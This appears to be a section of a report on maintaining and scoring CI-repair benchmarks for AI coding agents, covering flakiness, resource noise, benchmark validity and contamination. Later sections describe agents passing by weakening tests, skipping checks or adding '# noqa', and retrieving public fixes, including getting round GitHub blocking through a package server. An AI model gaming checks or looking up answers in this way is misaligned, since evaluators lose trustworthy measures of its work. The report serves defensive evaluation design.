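How often to re-run the instances depends on how the builder stored them. BugSwarm's pairs, which downloaded their libraries, broke at a rate of 32 in 1,795 every 12 days. At that rate, a benchmark the size of CI-Repair-Bench, with 567 instances, would lose about 26 a month, so a monthly check is reasonable for anything that uses the internet or GitHub's machines. If each run takes ten minutes, running both versions of all 567 instances takes 189 hours of machine time, which 20 machines can finish overnight. For images that run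 offline, two checks a year are probably enough. Running the reference fixes just before any large evaluation is also worthwhile.

When an instance fails its check:

1. Repeat the run a few times, ideally on another day, to rule out flakiness or a temporary outage.
2. Look for other instances that broke in the same round, since they may share a cause and a repair.
3. Repair the environment if possible, and leave the code, the checks and the reference fix alone.
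4. Run the failing version and the reference fix again, and grade the stored patches from earlier evaluations.
5. If the task has changed, give it a new ID. If nobody can repair it, retire it, but keep its files and the reason for its removal.

Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, with a digest (a short code computed from the files) that identifies the exact version of every task. One simple scheme goes from version 1.0 to 1.1 when repairs change no verdict on a stored patch, and to 2.0 when a verdict or the set of tasks changes. Every published score should include the version number, as Terminal-Bench shows. The company Z.ai had already released its own repaired version of the 89 tasks, and it often fixed the same problem differently. When the instructions and tests conflicted, Z.ai changed the instructions to describe what the tests check, while Buchanan and colleagues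 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Changing the instructions gives the AI system part of the answer, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The changelog should have an entry for each repair, with the date, the instance, the symptom, the cause, the fix and any verdicts that changed as a result. The maintainer should also save the logs of each check before GitHub deletes them.

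When instances are retired, the maintainer has to re-score earlier systems on the remaining ones, since comparing old and new scores can otherwise mislead. Suppose system A repaired 60 of 200 instances, or 30%. Later, 20 instances break permanently and the maintainer retires them. System B then repairs 57 of the remaining 180, or 31.7%, and appears to be ahead. But A had repaired only two of the retired instances, so it repaired 58 of the same 180, or 32.2%.

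If only the environment has changed, the maintainer can re-score an AI system by running its stored patches through the new checks, without using the system again. If the log, the instructions or the starting code has changed, the old patches were written for a different task, and the system has to attempt the new one. This is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, and the maintainer can then only report its score on the instances that have stayed the same.

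## What a score on such a benchmark can be trusted to mean

On the 180 instances that remain in the example above, system A leads system B by half a percentage point. Even in a perfectly maintained benchmark, a lead that small could come from luck or from a machine with more memory. Larger differences can mislead too, if the checks accept bad patches or one of the systems has already seen the fixes.

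### How many CI failures AI systems repair

Muna and colleagues tested four language models on all 567 instances of CI-Repair-Bench. They ran each model in the same program, in which it summarises the failure log, then picks suspicious files from those that recent commits changed, then writes a patch. If a formatting or linting tool reported the failure, the model can write the command that runs the tool instead of editing the code. The model gets one attempt per instance and is not given the result.

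The best model, GPT-5-mini, repaired 107 instances (18.9%). For 112 instances it produced no patch that could be applied. Of the 455 patches that did apply, 348 failed at least one check. DeepSeek-Coder repaired 15.9%, DeepSeek-Chat 13.2% and GPT-4o-mini 7.9%.

GPT-5-mini's results differ greatly by type of failure:

| Failure type | Labels | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 43 | 36% |
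| Linting | 208 | 37 | 18% |
| Tests, including assertion errors | 143 | 17 | 12% |
| Runtime errors | 85 | 9 | 11% |
| Syntax errors | 68 | 7 | 10% |
| Dependencies | 148 | 10 | 7% |
| Configuration, environment and package installation | 114 | 2 | 2% |
| Documentation and type checking | 6 | 1 | 17% |

A label counts as repaired only if the whole workflow passes, so a model that fixes the formatting but misses a broken test gets no credit for either. This helps explain why the figure is only 36%, even though a formatting tool can fix most formatting failures in a second. The repaired instances have 1.2 labels on average, and the others have 1.7.

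GPT-5-mini repaired more than twice as many instances as GPT-4o-mini with the same program, so Muna and colleagues go too far in concluding that success depends on how precisely the log locates the fault, "not model strength". GPT-5-mini's gains were largest on formatting and linting, though. The counts for the hardest types are too small to compare models. For example, DeepSeek-Chat repaired three of the 32 environment failures and GPT-5-mini repaired one.

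All four models and the method are well behind the agents of late 2026, which read files, run commands and correct their own mistakes before submitting. In *RETRACE*, published in October 2026, Muna and colleagues tested agents that work this way, with and without help from earlier repairs. They set aside the earliest 30% of each project's instances, worked out which change had solved which problem, and gave the agent the relevant cases. They used the other 408 instances for testing.

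| Agent and model | Instances | Repaired without earlier cases | Repaired with earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 408 | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 408 | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 200 of the 408 | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | The same 200 | 15.5% | 27.5% |

The last two rows use the same model on the same instances, but their scores without earlier cases differ by 7.5 points. A score therefore measures a model together with the software around it. Similarly, in the original evaluation, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 18.9% to 10.6% when Muna and colleagues replaced the model's step-by-step reading of the log with a keyword search.

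The two MiniMax rows for mini-SWE-agent are hard to reconcile. Earlier cases raised the score by 12.3 points on the full set of 408 instances but by only 4.5 on a random sample of 200 of them. For both figures to be right, the number of repairs on the other 208 instances must have risen from 34 to 75, a gain of about 20 points. A random split rarely produces such an uneven result, so the size of the 12.3-point gain is less certain than it appears.

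These models are still inexpensive, at 3 to 14 cents per attempt, and Muna and colleagues tested no frontier model. Frontier models could score much higher. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. It would be a mistake to quote 18.9% or even 32.8% as what AI can now do with CI failures.

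The results from BugSwarm data are older still. *CI Bench* turns BugSwarm's logs into prompts for existing repair tools and runs their patches in the environment of the original build. The best scores were 36% for SWE-Agent, 32% for Agentless and 13% for AutoCodeRover, all with models from 2024. With only 100 failures, a score of 36% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gap between the first two tools could be due to chance.

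### What a little flakiness does to a score

Even careful repetition before release leaves some flaky instances in a benchmark. Let p be the share of an AI system's patches that deserve to pass, q the chance that a good patch fails anyway, and r the chance that a bad patch passes. The expected score is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

Suppose a system truly repairs 60% of 567 instances, good patches fail by chance 1% of the time, and bad patches never pass. The expected score is 59.4%, so flakiness lowers the score by 0.6 points. The standard error, which is the typical error from testing on 567 failures instead of every failure of the same kind, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 567), or about 2.1 points. That is more than three times the effect of flakiness. The true standard error is higher, because the formula assumes independent instances and many of these come from the same few projects.

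For weak systems, bad patches that pass by chance affect the score more than correct patches that fail by chance. Suppose a system truly repairs 20% of tasks, 1% of correct patches fail by chance, and 1% of bad patches pass by chance. The chance failures lower its score by 0.2 percentage points, and the chance passes raise it by 0.8.

An AI system's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two kinds of agent software. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the attempt chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may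 be noise. A research group with spare computing time should usually use it for more attempts by the AI system before re-running the checks.

There are three situations in which a 1% rate of chance failures still matters.

Suppose two systems each produce 340 good patches. Each will lose three or four of them by chance, but not the same ones, so a gap of up to five instances (0.9 points) between their scores would not be unusual. Re-running the stored patches a few times removes most of this noise and takes little effort.

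It also helps to look only at the instances on which two systems disagree. Suppose A repairs 352 of 567 instances and B repairs 340, a lead of two percentage points. If A alone repairs 36 instances and B alone repairs 24, the comparison depends on those 60. Two equally good systems would split 60 disagreements at least that unevenly about one time in six, so A's lead is weak evidence. McNemar's test, which Muna and colleagues use in *RETRACE*, is based on this idea.

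An average failure rate of 1% could come from a few tasks, with 11 instances failing half the time and the other 556 never failing. The total score would be the same as before. But if all 11 were among the 32 instances with environment failures, good patches for those 32 would fail 17% of the time, and results broken down by failure type would make the AI system look worse at environment problems than it is.

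When a benchmark's verdicts are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Random errors in the verdicts slow this down but tend to average out over many attempts, while errors that always affect the same kind of solution do not. If the checks reject every patch that adds a library, the model learns not to add libraries, even where adding one is the best repair.

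### Re-running old evaluations

In their October 2026 studies, which found two unstable evaluations among 1,929, Ding and colleagues also asked whether unreliable verdicts had changed any decisions based on them. They studied the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software and uses scores on SWE-bench Verified to judge the new versions. Its creators published records of 6,006 evaluations of 245 versions. Ding and colleagues re-ran each evaluation of the leading versions six times.

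The 23 evaluations in which all six runs contradicted the record came from just four tasks:

| Evaluations | Tasks | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Two from Sphinx, a documentation tool | The tests fetch a web page, and the re-runs had no internet access |
| 7 | One from Astropy, an astronomy library | A later revision removed a test from the list of required ones |
| 7 | One from Django | Unknown; the difference did not recur on a second machine |

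In at least 16 of the 23, therefore, the tests or their environment had changed since the original evaluation, which is not flakiness in the usual sense.

Ding and colleagues then checked two decisions. The first was to rank the best version, which had solved 100 of 200 tasks, above the runner-up, which had solved 87. The second was to rank the full system above two simplified variants, whose best versions had solved 23 of 59 and 14 of 60. Neither decision changed when the researchers replaced the results of the unstable evaluations, or when they replaced those of all 23 contradictory ones. They also repeated the evaluations with newly built container images. The majority verdict across three runs changed in 16 evaluations (0.83%), but both decisions stayed the same.

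The result is less reassuring when scores are close. At least 13 verdicts would have had to change to displace the best version, and at least seven to change which variant ranked first. The 23 contradictory evaluations could have been enough to change the top-ranked variant, but 22 of them concerned versions of the full system, and the gains and losses cancelled out for the best version and its runner-up. Ding and colleagues also kept the original search history. A wrong verdict early on might have led the program to develop a different version, and re-running the records can't show what would have followed.

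In their other study, Ding and colleagues tested whether AI-written patches that had passed with internet access would still pass without it. They could check 281 patches that the official grader of SWE-bench Pro had accepted. The two conditions were identical in practice for the 222 patches in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so only the 59 in Go could show a difference. None of those 59 failed. This gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the failure rate if the patches are treated as independent, but they come from only 25 tasks. Counted by task, the limit is 11.3%. The study was meant to detect a loss of at least 3%, and its result does not rule out a loss of that size.

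They looked for more evidence in another 63 Go tasks. Patches for two of these tasks failed one offline run in three. But the reference fix for one of the two tasks crashed in the same way with its libraries available, so this extension was inconclusive under the rules they had set in advance.

As a control, they also re-ran 112 patches that the official grader had rejected. Nine of them, about one in twelve, passed every time in every condition, and nobody has established why.

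Ding and colleagues found a clearer problem when they supplied only the libraries that the reference fix needs. This is a natural way to build an offline grader, and the reference fix will always pass in it. They deliberately chose 11 tasks in which the reference fix changes a Go library. The reference fix passed on all 11, but six of 15 previously accepted patches failed. On one task, patches from three models had each added a version of the `semver` library that the grader did not have. All six patches passed once their own libraries were available.

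Because of how the tasks were chosen, 40% is not an estimate of how often this happens. But the problem matters for CI repair, where dependency problems are common and often have several correct solutions. Suppose two libraries in Farebox clash, and the developers fix this by requiring release 2.3 of one of them. An AI system requires 2.4, which works equally well, but its patch will fail in a container that holds only release 2.3. Running the reference fix won't reveal this fault, so the benchmark's builder needs to run a second correct solution. Patches that AI systems submitted earlier are an easy source of these.

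### Memory, processors and time

The machine an AI agent works on can affect its score more than flaky tests do. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model and agent software under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks described in the previous section. The settings ranged from stopping a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory to imposing no limit.

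Between these extremes, the score rose by six points, and the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. The score hardly changed up to about three times the recommended resources, since most of the attempts that the system stopped would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the infrastructure errors fell, which means the extra resources made the tasks easier. In one task, some models begin by installing several large data-analysis libraries. This works with enough memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the model has written any code.

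The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish both the guaranteed resources and the limit at which a container stops. It also recommends that readers be sceptical of leads below three points unless the settings match.

Ding and colleagues found that cutting the processor allowance to a sixteenth changed the majority verdict on only two of 1,929 evaluations. This is compatible with Anthropic's result because they re-ran the tests on finished patches, while Anthropic varied the resources available to the agent as it looked for a solution. Grading seems to tolerate a slow processor quite well, at least for those tasks, but the search for a repair is more sensitive to resource limits.

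Time limits have a similar effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex than in an agent called Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long for each task. The lower score had mainly measured how slowly the model worked in Terminus-2, which would not matter to somebody who can let a repair run overnight. Terminal-Bench switched to an eight-hour limit for every task in release 4.0, and the best models rarely reach it.

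In CI-Repair-Bench, the final check runs on GitHub's machines, so it is roughly the same for everybody. Each research group still chooses where its agent runs, how much memory it gets and how long it can work. Groups should report these settings with their scores.

### Repeatable and wrong

Everything so far concerns *repeatability*, which means that the same patch gets the same verdict each time. *Validity* is separate and requires the verdict to reflect whether the patch is a real repair. A grader that rejects every patch is perfectly repeatable but has no validity, because it gives real repairs and bad patches the same verdict.

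OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests that validity is the larger problem. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks by looking at the instructions, the tests and past attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which led to 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five experienced software engineers read each task, and this review counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share at about 30%, and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The defects were mostly of four kinds:

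- tests that demand details the instructions never mention
- instructions that leave out a requirement the hidden tests enforce
- tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass
- instructions that point to the wrong behavior

A model can pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that check too little. For others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or known the original solution. The maintainers released a second version with 642 tasks in September 2026.

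An error of 0.6 points from flakiness is tiny compared with 30% broken tasks. Rerunning the tests doesn't reveal the broken tasks, because a test that requires a function name the task never mentions will reject the same correct patch every time.

A benchmark of CI failures should have fewer defects of the first two kinds, because the AI system can read the checks in advance. A full workflow also checks more than a selected list of tests does. A patch for Farebox has to install, follow the formatting rules and pass every test in both jobs, while in SWE-bench a patch that fails the formatting check can still count as correct.

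The other two kinds remain. A log can show only the first of several failures, and a project's own tests may check too little. The second Farebox function, for example, has the wrong age limit and no test, so a patch that corrects only the first function passes the whole workflow. The developers' CI would have accepted that patch too, so the verdict matches the project's checks, but six-year-olds would still travel free wherever the program uses the second function.

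Requiring the full workflow to pass can also be too strict. Muna and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives no credit for partial repairs. An AI system that fixes a difficult bug but leaves one line over the length limit gets the same score as one that submits nothing. This standard is reasonable for a tool that works without supervision, but results for individual jobs would be more informative for a tool that assists a developer.

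### Passing by weakening the checks

A failed workflow can pass again because somebody repaired the program or because somebody removed the check that failed. On Monday's version of Farebox, an AI system could change the expected fare for a six-year-old from 2.50 to 0, mark the test to be skipped, or edit the workflow to ignore the result of the test step. Each of these patches would make the workflow pass every time it was run.

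CI-Repair-Bench allows such edits because some real repairs require them. Muna and colleagues mention no further check for weakened tests when they describe the scoring, so some of the 107 successful patches may have passed by weakening tests. One person could read all 107 in a day or two and publish how many did.

Researchers check for this behavior in coding agents. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which sorts 1,100 failed runs by coding agents into five types of failure, lists altering tests to suit a patch as one sign of insufficient validation. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) examines repairs of rule violations in 25 pull requests. Its first scorer reads the code without building it, so it could accept a change that breaks the program or deletes a feature. The researchers therefore added a check that the program still builds and the feature is still there. In the workflow that gave agents the most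 useful feedback, this check rejected 35 repairs that the first scorer had accepted, 21 of them from the smallest model, Claude Haiku. The larger models did much better. Sonnet produced a repair that passed both in 90% of runs, and Fable did so in 93%.

The simplest protection is to restore the original tests before grading. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this by removing all changes to test files, and to one test settings file, from every patch. Ding and colleagues discovered this when they prepared their re-runs.

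For CI repair, restoring everything would make some instances unsolvable. In the Sanic instance, the developers repaired the failure by rewriting a test, so an AI system that can't edit tests has nothing to repair. A better rule uses the reference fix to decide:

1. If the reference fix leaves the tests, the tool settings and the workflow alone, restore all of them to their original state before grading.
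2. If the reference fix changes some of these files, allow changes to those files only.
3. In every case, compare the tests and steps that ran with those in the developers' passing version. Fewer tests, or a step that no longer runs, should send the patch to a human reader.

This rule still rejects some valid repairs. For example, a developer might fix a version clash in the program's code, while an AI system fixes it just as well in the workflow. A patch can also weaken a check from inside the program. A comment such as `# noqa` tells some linting tools to ignore a line, and restoring the settings files won't undo it. Developers have legitimate uses for such comments, so the builder can't ban them, but can count the new ones in each patch and read them.

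### When the fix is already public

An AI system can also pass by recalling the developers' fix instead of working one out. OpenAI's probing of SWE-bench Verified, described at the start, showed that models can memorise fixes from their training data. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the models in *RETRACE*, came out in February 2026, about a year after the fixes in CI-Repair-Bench became public, so its training data may well have included some of them.

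Besides memorising a fix, an agent can look it up as it works. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own AI model, had an agent read records of attempts at SWE-bench Pro. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor hid the later Git history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

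These numbers suggest that Opus didn't need most of the fixes it looked up. If 63% of its successes had depended on them, the score would have fallen by about 55 points, but it fell by 14. So Opus could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without them. Part of the 14-point drop may also come from losing documentation, since removing internet access blocks that as well as the answers.

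In a CI benchmark the fix is especially easy to find. It is usually a few commits later on the same branch, and a full copy of the repository includes those commits even when the agent starts from the failing version. Builders should delete everything after the failing commit from the agent's copy. Blocking GitHub's website is not enough, because agents can reach the same code by other routes. Ding and colleagues cite a report of agents fetching code from GitHub through a package server.

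Cutting off the internet would close these routes but could repeat the problem of the six rejected patches, since correct repairs sometimes need libraries that the reference fix does not. A workable compromise is to give the agent and the grader access only to a package server that excludes the project's own package. Ding and colleagues excluded that package when they supplied the missing libraries, because later releases of the project could contain the fix. For Python, a dated package index also keeps out later releases.

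None of this helps if the model memorised the fix in training. One way to check is to compare its scores on failures from before and after its training data ends. If it repairs 50% of the older failures and 35% of the newer ones, memorisation is a plausible reason, but the newer failures may be harder. Running another model whose training data ends before both groups helps distinguish the two explanations, because its score should fall only if the newer failures are harder. The comparison needs large groups, since with 100 failures in each, the margin of error on a 15-point drop is about 14 points.
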